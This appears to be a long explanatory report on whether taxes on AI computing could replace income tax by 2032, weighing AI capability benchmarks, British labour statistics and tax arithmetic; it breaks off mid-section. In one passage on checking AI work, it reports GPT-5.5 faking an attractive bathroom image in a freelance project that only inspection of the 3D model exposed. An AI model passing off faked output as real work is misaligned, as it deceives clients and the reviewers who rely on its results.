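# Tom Blomfield's prediction that taxes on AI computing will replace income tax

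## What Blomfield predicted and what governments tax now

In April 2026 Tom Blomfield, a founder of the British online bank Monzo, predicted that income tax will disappear within five to six years and that governments will fund themselves by taxing the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI). His forecast reflects an older and broader worry about tax revenue. Rich countries raise much of their revenue from people's pay, and a machine that does the same work earns no pay. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) list the erosion of the tax base (what governments tax, such as wages or profits) among the main economic risks of AI, and they propose a charge on the use of AI as a remedy.

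Blomfield made his prediction in an interview with the journalist Robert Peston, who presents Goalhanger's business podcast *The Rest Is Money* with fellow journalist Steph McGovern. The episode, "Monzo founder: AI will kill income tax", appeared on 13 April 2026. Rowe quotes the central remark in *Income tax will be dead within five years*: "I don't think we'll tax human labour, we'll tax compute". Governments would "use the proceeds to pay for government".

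The press accounts differ on how soon Blomfield predicted income tax would end. Rowe and Sledge (2026) both give five years in *Income tax will become obsolete within five years*. Telecomlive's *AI job losses may kill income tax in five years* and Agarwal's (2026) *AI could end income tax in 5 years* give "five to six years" in the text, although their headlines mention only five. It is fairer to hold Blomfield to the longer period.

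It is also unclear exactly what Blomfield would tax. In Rowe's version, he would tax "compute, [meaning systems like] data centres". Only the words joining the two terms are in brackets, so "data centres" was apparently his own phrase, and he may have meant it as the next item in a list rather than a definition of compute. Agarwal's quotation has an ellipsis after "compute", and in one press account he also names "inference tokens". If he was listing separate things, his tax would cover the machines, the buildings that hold them and customers' use of them. Taxes on these could fall on different companies, or even in different countries.

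Compute is the processing that computer chips do to build and run AI systems. The word also refers to the chips and other hardware themselves, most of which are in data centres, buildings full of networked computers. AI companies use compute for training, which builds a model by adjusting it over vast amounts of text and other data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training is a large job done before the first sale, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Models read and write in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data, and companies usually bill by the token. *Why we need more compute for inference* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. At that rate, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens.

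A compute tax is a tax on AI hardware, its capacity, its operations or the electricity it uses. A token tax applies at a later stage. Irwin and colleagues define it as a usage-based surcharge on inference at the point of sale. On the wider reading, Blomfield's words cover both.

### Who made the prediction

Blomfield is an entrepreneur, and his biographers mention no background in public finance. According to Cass Business School's *The future of banking?*, he studied law at Oxford and worked as a management consultant before co-founding the payments company GoCardless and then, in 2015, the bank Monzo with four others. He left Monzo in 2021, according to eFinancialCareers' *Fintech founder has ominous observations about engineers on £100k salaries*. He later became a partner at Y Combinator, an American firm that funds and advises start-ups. In *Backstory*, Y Combinator's president, Tan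 (2024), places him among the very few people who have founded two billion-dollar companies.

When he spoke in April, Blomfield was backing young technology companies at Y Combinator. On 13 July he announced that he was taking leave from Y Combinator to join Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined its compute team to work alongside Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer. In *Anthropic Recruits Monzo Co-Founder to Tackle Compute Issues* (PYMNTS, 2026), Gail Weiner, the founder of a British AI consultancy, describes Anthropic's commitments to a million of Google's AI chips, several gigawatts of capacity and deals worth tens of billions.

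Blomfield now works for a company that would be among the first to pay the tax he predicted, which is hardly a motive for having predicted it. But the other half of his forecast, that AI will soon do nearly all paid work, suits anyone who invests in AI companies or sells their products. That is only a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

### The reasoning, step by step

Burke (2026), in *Monzo founder makes dark prediction about your job in AI future*, gives the fullest account of why Blomfield expects wages to disappear. He thinks employers will stop hiring junior staff and rely on AI and a few senior people, then do without the senior people too. "Knowledge work is the first thing that falls", he told Peston, and he suggested that this could happen in as little as five years. Sledge adds his example of tax accounting, which he thought might soon need almost nobody. These predictions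 depend on his forecast that AI systems which were "very narrow geniuses" in April would be "generalisable" by the end of 2026. He expects people with a manual trade to keep their value for longer, until capable robots arrive, and he conceded that manufacturing the robots will take a while.

That concession fits poorly with the headline. Blomfield predicted that knowledge work would last about five years. He was much less specific about when superintelligent AI and robots everywhere would mean that "humans are not economically useful anymore", saying "I think that will happen in our lifetime". Yet he expects income tax to go on the earlier schedule, while electricians, carers and builders are still earning. A finance ministry that had just lost the tax on lawyers' salaries would have little reason to stop taxing everybody else's.

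Some evidence supports Blomfield's prediction. In a chapter on tax options before the 2025 Budget, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, observed that the government increasingly depends on a relatively small number of taxpayers for a large share of its revenue. Many well-paid people do the desk work that he expects AI to take first, so revenue could fall faster than employment. It would still have to fall a very long way before income tax was effectively gone.

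What Blomfield said aloud covers only the beginning and the end of an argument. For the conclusion to follow, something like the whole of this chain has to hold:

1. AI, and after it robots, take over most of the work that people now do for pay.
2. The tax that people paid on their lost wages is lost as well, and existing taxes on profits, investment income and spending do not make up the difference.
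3. Lawmakers can define computing clearly enough to charge a tax on it.
4. The tax raises enough to replace what governments now get from wages.
5. Taxing computing is a better choice than the alternatives, such as heavier taxes on profits or on consumption.
6. Governments can collect the tax when the computers stand in another country.
7. Legislatures enact it, and let income tax go, by 2031 or 2032.

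Blomfield himself covers the first step at length. The second is the premise of the whole episode, and the published description includes the question of how governments can replace "all the lost taxes" if AI replaces all or most jobs. The accounts by Rowe, Sledge and Burke contain very little about steps three to six. They include no tax rate, no estimate of revenue, and no rule for a company that runs its models abroad.

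A chain of seven steps is less likely to hold than it seems. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independent of the others, all seven would hold about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). But the steps do affect one another. Mass unemployment among voters would put pressure on legislators to act, so if the first step holds, the last becomes more likely than it looks today. The fifth step bears on whether governments should do as Blomfield says, and only indirectly on whether they will, because they have often enacted taxes that economists advised against.

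### What governments tax now

Britain will collect a record 37.4 per cent of national income in tax in 2026–27, according to the forecast that the IFS used. Income tax, National Insurance (a payroll tax on employees, employers and the self-employed) and value-added tax (VAT, a tax on what people spend) are forecast to make up two thirds of tax revenue in 2029–30. Rowe puts income tax and National Insurance alone at 42 per cent of government revenue. Capital gains tax, inheritance tax and the stamp duties on purchases bring in 4 per cent. The taxes that fall mostly on work thus raise about ten times as much as the taxes on owning, selling and inheriting assets. This imbalance also motivated a paper by the AI company OpenAI, which the same news stories reported.

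The table shows what each tax applies to and its nearest US equivalent. The amounts are the IFS's estimates of how much raising each rate by one percentage point would bring in per year by 2029–30. They are a convenient measure of how much income or spending is subject to each tax.

| British tax | What it falls on | Yield of one more percentage point | US federal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Wages, self-employed profits, pensions, rent, interest, dividends | £10.9 billion | Individual income tax |
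| National Insurance, workers' part | Earnings only | £8.5 billion | Payroll tax, workers' part |
| National Insurance, employers' part | Employees' pay | £6.0 billion, if employers pass the cost on through lower pay | Payroll tax, employers' part |
| VAT | Spending on most goods and services | £9.9 billion, on the main rate | None |
| Corporation tax | Company profits | – | Corporate income tax |
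| Capital taxes | Capital gains, inheritances, share purchases | – | Capital gains within individual income tax; estate tax |

These yields give rough totals. If one point on income tax raises £10.9 billion, the 20 points of the basic rate raise about £218 billion. People with higher incomes also pay 40 or 45 per cent on part of what they earn, so income tax must bring in well over £200 billion a year. The same calculation for VAT, at its main rate of 20 per cent, gives just under £200 billion.

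The American federal government depends on taxing work at least as heavily as Britain's does. Its largest source of revenue is the individual income tax, followed by the payroll taxes for pensions and health care. The corporate income tax raises far less than either. The federal government has no VAT, so if wages shrank while profits and spending held up, it would have to create a large tax on spending, which Britain already has.

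Blomfield's remark about no longer taxing "human labour" describes the end of National Insurance better than the end of income tax. British income tax applies to pensions, rents, interest and dividends as well as wages, and some of those incomes would presumably grow if machines did the work and their owners collected the returns. National Insurance applies only to earnings, so it would disappear if wages did.

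Britain has no tax on computing. The IFS's list of the smaller indirect taxes includes duties on fuel, tobacco and alcohol and levies on plastic packaging, soft drinks and vaping, but no tax on AI or computing.

### What would count as coming true

On a strict reading, the prediction comes true only if Parliament, or Congress in the United States, abolishes income tax. This is the version in the headlines, and it is very demanding. A country that stopped taxing wages but still taxed dividends and rents would not meet it, though most people would think Blomfield had been largely right.

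On a looser reading, Blomfield's prediction requires only that taxes on AI raise more than income tax does. It is reasonable to interpret his words broadly here and count taxes on AI hardware, data centres, the electricity they use, and tokens. Ordinary corporation tax on AI companies' profits and VAT on chatbot subscriptions should not count, because both already exist and nobody would call them a replacement for income tax.

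To pass even the loose test, British taxes on AI would have to rise from zero to more than £200 billion a year if income tax revenue held steady. By comparison, the freeze in income tax and National Insurance thresholds, which began in 2021 and was due to run until 2028, is estimated to raise £51.1 billion a year by 2029–30. The prediction would also pass if income tax revenue collapsed to £10 billion and a modest levy on data centres raised £11 billion, even though hospitals and pensions would go unfunded. Blomfield said that the proceeds would pay for government, so a fair version of the loose test must also require the new taxes to replace roughly all the lost income tax revenue.

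The deadline is easier to determine. Five to six years after the broadcast is April 2031 to April 2032, which is almost exactly the British tax year 2031–32.

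## Whether AI could replace most paid work by 2032

Blomfield predicted that AI would become "generalisable" by the end of 2026, and his timetable for desk jobs depends on that change. He has long held the underlying belief. The Economist's podcast interview *Tom Blomfield of Y Combinator* (2026), from February, already presented him as convinced that AI will outcompete humans at every job.

### Whether AI generalised in 2026

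Blomfield's argument about tax requires AI to "generalise" in the sense of doing a person's whole job to the standard an employer expects, because that is what employers pay wages for. The word could also mean that a model's skill at problems with a checkable answer, such as a proof or a computer program, carries over to work that needs judgement. If it means only that a single model can handle many subjects, the forecast was true before Blomfield made it, because ChatGPT could do that in 2022.

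The models of late 2026 are strongest in mathematics. Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes their rapid progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematical enquiry. Patel replies that the models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

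Software is the other subject in which AI models are strong. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the company's Fable 5.1 at tasks where a computer can check the result. It relied mainly on a test of how well the model could speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit the summary. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The leading companies' models have slightly different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on an index that combines many tests. Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering.

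Companies train models for these subjects by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model each time it succeeds and so needs a quick, clear signal of success. Running a program gives that signal, but nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR examined how much this difference matters in its November update, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's best-known chart measures each task by the time a person needs for it, and in the original version the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. The update added open-ended work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of the original report, Kinniment,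 Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Ordinary office work lies somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their employer, the research institute Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning a research project. They graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier trial, an Epoch researcher had tried to have AI do his job, and it failed every task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

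The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, based on real freelance projects such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI system's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system scored 2.5 per cent when the index began, and less than eight months later Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent. Another sixfold rise like this would take the score to about 100 per cent. Scores on such tests usually climb more slowly towards the top, where only the hardest items remain, but it would be rash to assume that this one will still be low in 2032.

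METR's doubling time, which is drawn from coding tasks, is also a poor guide to when AI will be able to do an architect's or a film editor's work. On the index, projects that took a professional longer were no harder for the models. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours.

Even a high score on the index would not show that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. In a job, somebody has to work out what the task is, ask the right colleague and notice when the client has changed his mind. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI as good as most human experts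 at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

AI is now superb in some subjects, useful in very many, and not yet a substitute for the typical office worker. Even Patel (2026), who expects extremely fast progress, calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* and considers AI worse than humans at almost everything. He writes that it can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". With a few weeks of 2026 left, Blomfield's forecast looks wrong in the sense that matters to his argument. Even being a year or two early would matter, because his forecast covers only five or six years.

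### Why jobs and pay trail behind ability

Firms' use of AI tends to lag behind what AI can do, and changes in employment and pay tend to lag behind firms' use of it.

Firms adopt AI more slowly than the technology improves because even a capable model starts without information about the firm. Somebody has to connect it to the firm's records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and check its output. Wyclif's Dust, a newsletter, compares this with a very clever person who changes career and still needs a long time to learn the new job. It distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a human, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a human.

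Checking AI's work is a larger obstacle than it sounds. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and tuned it on older models. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a reviewer could detect this only by looking at the underlying 3D model. An employer who has to pay a professional to open every file saves less than the difference between a worker's pay and the model's price.

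AI companies face the fewest of these obstacles and have adopted AI very quickly. Patel cites figures from OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who used AI coding most went from about $1,000 of it a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its research and development work by August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

Elsewhere, change has been slower. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup's third-quarter survey found that 53 per cent of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies, 37 per cent saw any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

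Employment lags behind adoption because a firm can use the time it saves to take on more work, improve the product, or shorten the working day. If it does want fewer people, leaving posts empty is usually easier than dismissing anyone, but cutting staff this way takes years. Total pay may fall more slowly still, since many people who lose one job find another, often at a lower wage, and those who keep theirs may earn more for supervising the machines. Blomfield's best answer would be that people can't escape into another job once AI can do that one as well. That argument is strong if AI can do everything, but much weaker if it meets only about two thirds of Epoch's marking criteria.

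Physical work adds another delay. A company can quickly copy a finished model onto thousands of servers, but somebody must build, deliver and maintain every robot. The researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots at roughly human speed in simple tasks such as folding laundry. Rewiring an old house or lifting a frail patient out of bed is much harder, and a mistake could injure someone.

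### British jobs in autumn 2026

The newest British statistics show that the labour market is weak but employment is holding up. Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) reports an employment rate of 75.4 per cent for July to September, up from 75.1 per cent a year earlier. Unemployment fell to 4.6 per cent, from 4.9 per cent in the Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) reports that employment rose by 155,000 and includes a caution from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain.

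Payroll records, by contrast, show the number of employees falling. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) shows 111,000 fewer employees on payrolls in the year to August, a fall of 0.4 per cent, and ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) gives a drop of 34,000 for October. These records leave out the self-employed, which is one reason the two measures can differ. Pay is still growing, though more slowly. The ONS says total pay is at its lowest in nearly six years, but this must refer to pay growth, because the same bulletin calls regular wage growth relatively stable.

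Vacancies are the weakest of the UK labour market indicators. Employers had 690,000 in August to October, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). That was 22,000 fewer than in May to July and the lowest number since 2014 outside the pandemic. Small firms account for most of the decline, and they told the ONS that labour costs were the reason. The Irish Times' *UK unemployment falls to lowest in a year but vacancies slide* (2026) gives the same cause. Employers' National Insurance went up in April 2025, which made new employees more expensive whether or not AI could do their work.

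The job losses are also concentrated in hospitality and retail, not in the work Blomfield has in mind. Language models could replace many other workers before waiters and shop assistants. Vigar quotes a loss of 140,000 jobs in the two sectors over the past year, which exceeds the whole fall in payroll numbers, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same months or people. If the comparison is roughly right, employment in the rest of the economy, which includes most desk work, held level or grew slightly.

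Entry-level job adverts in Britain seem to have done no worse than vacancies in general. Press coverage of Blomfield's prediction cited the job site Adzuna, which counted 35 per cent fewer entry-level adverts in December 2025 than in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, as Sledge reports. Late 2022 was an unusual starting point because British employers were still hiring heavily after the pandemic. The ONS then recorded about 1.2 million vacancies of every kind. That total has since fallen to 690,000, a drop of around 42 per cent over a period ten months longer. Most of the decline in entry-level adverts therefore needs no explanation specific to beginners. Higher interest rates and labour costs would reduce entry-level and other vacancies alike, and December is a quieter month for recruitment than November.

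Morgan Stanley warned early in 2026 that an AI jobs crisis would hit Britain harder than other countries because Britain depends so heavily on professional services. Sledge says that professional services made up 81 per cent of output in 2025. Rowe gives the same percentage for the whole services sector, which must be right, since that sector includes shops, schools, hospitals and restaurants as well as law firms and banks. The warning may still be sound, but desk work exposed to AI accounts for much less than 81 per cent of Britain's output.

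### Studies of the jobs most exposed to AI

Economists cannot separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates by counting job adverts, so they try comparing jobs that AI could do with jobs it could not. Two of the most careful studies of 2025 reached different answers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age group from late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The gap remained after they allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, such as a loss of orders. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated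 in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI entirely, and there was no such decline where AI mostly assists.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 Danish occupations exposed to AI, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. Users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time.

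Both results could be correct. The Danish study measures workers of all ages, and a firm that stops hiring graduates barely changes the average pay of its existing staff. Danish firms may also have reacted later than American ones. Neither study covers the models of 2026, which can work alone for hours, so the Danish result in particular is weak evidence about the next five years. But even the American effect is small relative to the whole economy. If young workers in exposed occupations held 3 per cent of all jobs, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would remove about 0.4 per cent of all jobs, and a smaller share of total pay, because beginners earn less than average.

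A newer count, by the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, found that American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The true number could be higher, because companies may not disclose that AI helped them cut jobs. It could also be lower, because investors tend to prefer hearing that a company is adopting AI to hearing that it hired too many people. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so 100,000 is about one in 1,600.

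### Forecasts of full automation

None of this rules out a sudden change. The people who expect one base their case on how AI research will change rather than on today's job figures. They argue that AI will first automate that research, and that faster research will then remove the weaknesses that keep AI out of other jobs.

On 13 November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had previously estimated that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He reasons that AI research resembles the mathematics at which models already excel. Researchers can measure how well a new model predicts unseen text, so AI can try thousands of ideas and keep those that improve the score. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

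Critics reply that choosing the right thing to measure takes most of the effort. Cindy Wu had raised this objection, arguing that turning vague goals into scores that a model cannot raise by cheating is slow and costly. Patel answers that advances in learning methods have usually spread far beyond the problem they were invented to solve. Researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be able to write and draw as well. This is a good precedent, but reasoning models have also spread from school mathematics to many other subjects, and they still leave the gap that METR and Epoch found this autumn.

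In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of AI chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

The widest disagreement appears in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts that chance at about 20 per cent, because he doubts that better software alone can keep multiplying progress on a fixed stock of chips. His median date for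 full automation is 2040, eight years after Blomfield's limit.

Patel's date suits Blomfield's prediction best, but AI that matched every expert in 2030 would still have only one to two years to spread through the economy before the deadline. It might well spread faster than today's models, since it could learn each job by itself and would need less supervision. But the trades would still need robots, existing contracts would have to run out, and some customers and regulators would want a human to sign off. If Erdil's date is right, income tax on wages will easily last past 2032.

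### How far total pay would have to fall

For tax purposes, AI replacing most paid work would mean total pay falling by at least half. A fall of about nine tenths is a fairer threshold for wages no longer mattering as a tax base. From December 2026, about five and a third years remain until April 2032, the later end of Blomfield's range. In that time, total pay would have to shrink by 12 per cent a year to halve (0.88^5.33 ≈ 0.5), or by 35 per cent a year to fall by nine tenths.

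For comparison, in the worst economic collapse in modern American history, wages and salaries in the national accounts fell by about 42 per cent between 1929 and 1933, and part of that reflected falling prices.

| Change | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| British pay, if it halves by April 2032 | −50% | −12% |
| British pay, if it loses nine tenths by April 2032 | −90% | −35% |
| American pay in the Great Depression, 1929–33 | about −42% | −13% |
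| Employees on British payrolls, year to August 2026 | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| American job cuts attributed to AI, first half of 2026, as a share of all jobs | about −0.06% | about −0.1% |

Even the lower threshold therefore requires a fall nearly as steep as the Great Depression's, lasting more than a year longer. No such fall has started. A 0.4 per cent rise in average pay would offset the fall in British payroll numbers, so total pay in cash has almost certainly kept growing. The longer it grows, the faster it would have to fall afterwards to reach either threshold by April 2032. Even if pay merely held steady until the start of 2030, when AI would match Patel's experts, it would then have to fall by about 27 per cent a year to halve by that date, and by 64 per cent a year to lose nine tenths.

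## How lost wages become lost tax revenue

Total pay in Britain has not begun to fall. If AI takes over a job for good, the Treasury loses the tax on the salary, but the money that paid the salary goes to somebody else. How much revenue the Treasury loses overall depends on who gets that money and how the law taxes them.

### A job at £50,000

An employee in England who earns £50,000 a year pays no income tax on the first £12,570 and 20 per cent on the rest, according to the government's payroll guide, *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*. The employee also pays 8 per cent National Insurance on earnings above the same threshold, and the employer pays 15 per cent on earnings above £5,000. VAT depends on what the employee buys. The table assumes that the employee spends half of take-home pay on things taxed at the standard rate of 20 per cent, so a sixth of that spending is VAT.

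| Tax | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 20% of £37,430 | £7,486 |
| Employee's National Insurance | 8% of £37,430 | £2,994 |
| Employer's National Insurance | 15% of £45,000 | £6,750 |
| Total on the salary | | £17,230 |
| VAT on the employee's spending | one sixth of £19,760 | about £3,300 |

The job costs the employer £56,750 in salary and employer National Insurance. The government takes 30 per cent of that, or about 36 per cent including VAT on what the employee spends.

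Once an AI system does the work, the employer saves the £56,750. If it could keep the whole sum as profit, it would owe corporation tax at 25 per cent, the main rate in *Corporation Tax rates and allowances* for companies with profits over £250,000. That comes to £14,188, only about £3,000 less than the tax on the salary. If the company then paid out the rest to British shareholders, the Treasury could even collect more than it did from the salary. At 10.75 per cent, the lowest dividend rate in BDO's *Tax Data Guide 2026/27*, the payout would yield another £4,575, and higher-rate taxpayers would owe more than three times as much. But much dividend income is exempt from this tax. Pension funds and Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs) receive dividends tax-free, and foreign shareholders generally owe Britain nothing on them. A company can also keep the money and let its share price rise instead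 of paying dividends.

Competition may force the employer to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. Its profit then stays the same, and customers owe no tax on what they save. But they usually spend that money on something else, and the government then taxes it as someone else's wage or profit. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a study by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues for the Windfall Trust, therefore overstates the loss when it concludes that such gains escape tax altogether.

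The Treasury loses most when money once spent on wages goes to a foreign AI company. The employer deducts the fee from its taxable profit, just as it used to deduct the salary, and normally reclaims any VAT on it. The AI company pays tax on its profit at home, and the Treasury gets nothing unless the company has a taxable presence in Britain. Banks and insurers are a partial exception because most of what they sell is exempt from VAT, so they cannot reclaim most of the VAT on what they buy. A bank that replaces staff with a bought-in AI service therefore pays up to 20 per cent on the bill in VAT it cannot reclaim.

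| Where the £56,750 goes | UK tax in the first round | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and employer's National Insurance | £17,230 | – |
| Employer's profit, kept in the company | £14,188 | −£3,043 |
| Employer's profit, paid out to a basic-rate taxpayer | £18,763 | +£1,533 |
| Lower prices | nothing | −£17,230 |
| Foreign AI company with no taxable presence in Britain | nothing | −£17,230 |
| £30,000 to profit, £16,750 to lower prices, £10,000 to a foreign AI company | £7,500 | −£9,730 |

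The mixture in the last row is invented, but any real case will be some mixture. An employer that paid the entire saving to an AI company would have no reason to switch. In the mixed case, the Treasury loses 56 per cent of the tax on the salary. It loses the VAT as well only if those who now receive the money save it or spend it abroad.

This assumes that the employee never works again. If the same person found another job at £35,000, the salary would bring in £10,780 in income tax and National Insurance. Together with the £7,500 of corporation tax, that would leave the Treasury about £1,000 better off than before. Ordinary automation, in which people move to other work, therefore does little harm to revenue. The harm is serious only if people stay out of work or take a very large pay cut.

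The result also depends heavily on the salary. At £150,000, income tax and both kinds of National Insurance come to about £80,500, or 47 per cent of what the job costs. If that whole cost became British profit instead, corporation tax on it would be about £42,900. The loss would then be twelve times as large as in the first example, on a salary three times as large. Blomfield's focus on desk jobs therefore matters most at high salaries. The British tax authority's *Income Tax Liabilities Statistics* (HMRC, 2025) projected that the 3.1 per cent of taxpayers in the top band would owe 39.9 per cent of all income tax in 2025–26.

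### Why profits bear less tax than pay

Averages over the whole economy show a wider gap than the £50,000 job does. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), by Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), uses effective tax rates (tax paid as a share of income) of 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits. The figure for wages is probably too high. The OBR divides all income tax and National Insurance, which come to 18½ per cent of GDP, by wages and salaries, which are 40 per cent, but some of that tax comes from pensioners, landlords and the self-employed. Wages are still taxed at a higher rate than profits on any reasonable definition.

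One reason is that governments want companies to invest. Britain lets a company deduct the full cost of most new equipment from its profits in the year of purchase, a rule known as full expensing. Suppose a company spends £100,000 on a server that brings in £110,000 a year later and is then worthless. Without tax, the return is 10 per cent. With a 25 per cent tax and full expensing, the deduction saves £25,000, so the server effectively costs £75,000. The company later pays £27,500 in tax and keeps £82,500, which is still a 10 per cent return. The tax reduces only what a company earns above the normal return, the profit just large enough to make an investment worth its cost and risk. An employer can also deduct a salary in full, but the employee then pays income tax on it, and there is no equivalent income tax for a server.

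Many economists think the normal return should go untaxed. A tax on it makes spending later more expensive than spending now, and the effect compounds. At 5 per cent a year, £100 grows to £432 in thirty years, but if the government takes two fifths of each year's return, it grows to only £243. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a working paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026) for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, shows that in a standard model a government can always replace such a tax with one on consumption and leave nobody worse off. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that economists disagree. Diamond and Saez, for instance, recommended in 2011 that governments tax income from capital, including the normal return.

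Wages are also easier to tax in practice. Employers withhold tax from every pay packet, whereas investors owe tax on a share's gain only when they choose to sell. Companies can move profits and investment abroad more easily than most workers can emigrate.

In the United States, the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on equipment and software widened for years. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the effective tax rate on labour was roughly 25 to 33 per cent, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax law. They argued that this gap encouraged firms to automate work even where a machine was barely better than a person. Much of the 2017 law's effect came from temporary full expensing, which began to phase out in 2023. Congress restored it permanently in July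 2025, so the 5 per cent estimate is probably a fair guide again.

Britain has since raised taxes on both employment and investment income. The rise in employers' National Insurance in April 2025 added about £1,100 to the cost of the £50,000 job. Dividend tax rose by two percentage points for basic-rate and higher-rate taxpayers in April 2026 (Young, 2026, *Tax on savers and investors will breach £28 billion*), and the rates on savings interest will follow in 2027. BDO lists the same increase for rental income.

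### The most that taxes on labour can raise

If labour's share of income shrinks, a government could try to make up the loss by taxing the remaining wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood work out how far that could go. Their answer is a ceiling on revenue from labour taxes, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α (alpha) is capital's share of output, the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software, and 1 − α is labour's share. ε (epsilon) measures how strongly work responds to pay. If ε is 0.5, people work about 0.5 per cent more when their take-home pay per hour rises by 1 per cent.

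The formula comes from a trade-off between taxing each pound more heavily and having less output to tax. A tax at rate τ (tau) leaves workers with 1 − τ of each pound they earn, and the amount they work is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. In the Cobb-Douglas production function that Korinek and Lockwood use, output is proportional to labour raised to the power 1 − α. Revenue is the tax rate times labour's share times output, so it is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). Raising τ makes the first factor larger and the second smaller, and revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the ceiling.

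The last column of the table shows what a flat rate of 34 per cent would raise instead. Income tax and National Insurance now take about that share of Britain's labour income, which is 55 per cent of GDP on the OBR's broad measure.

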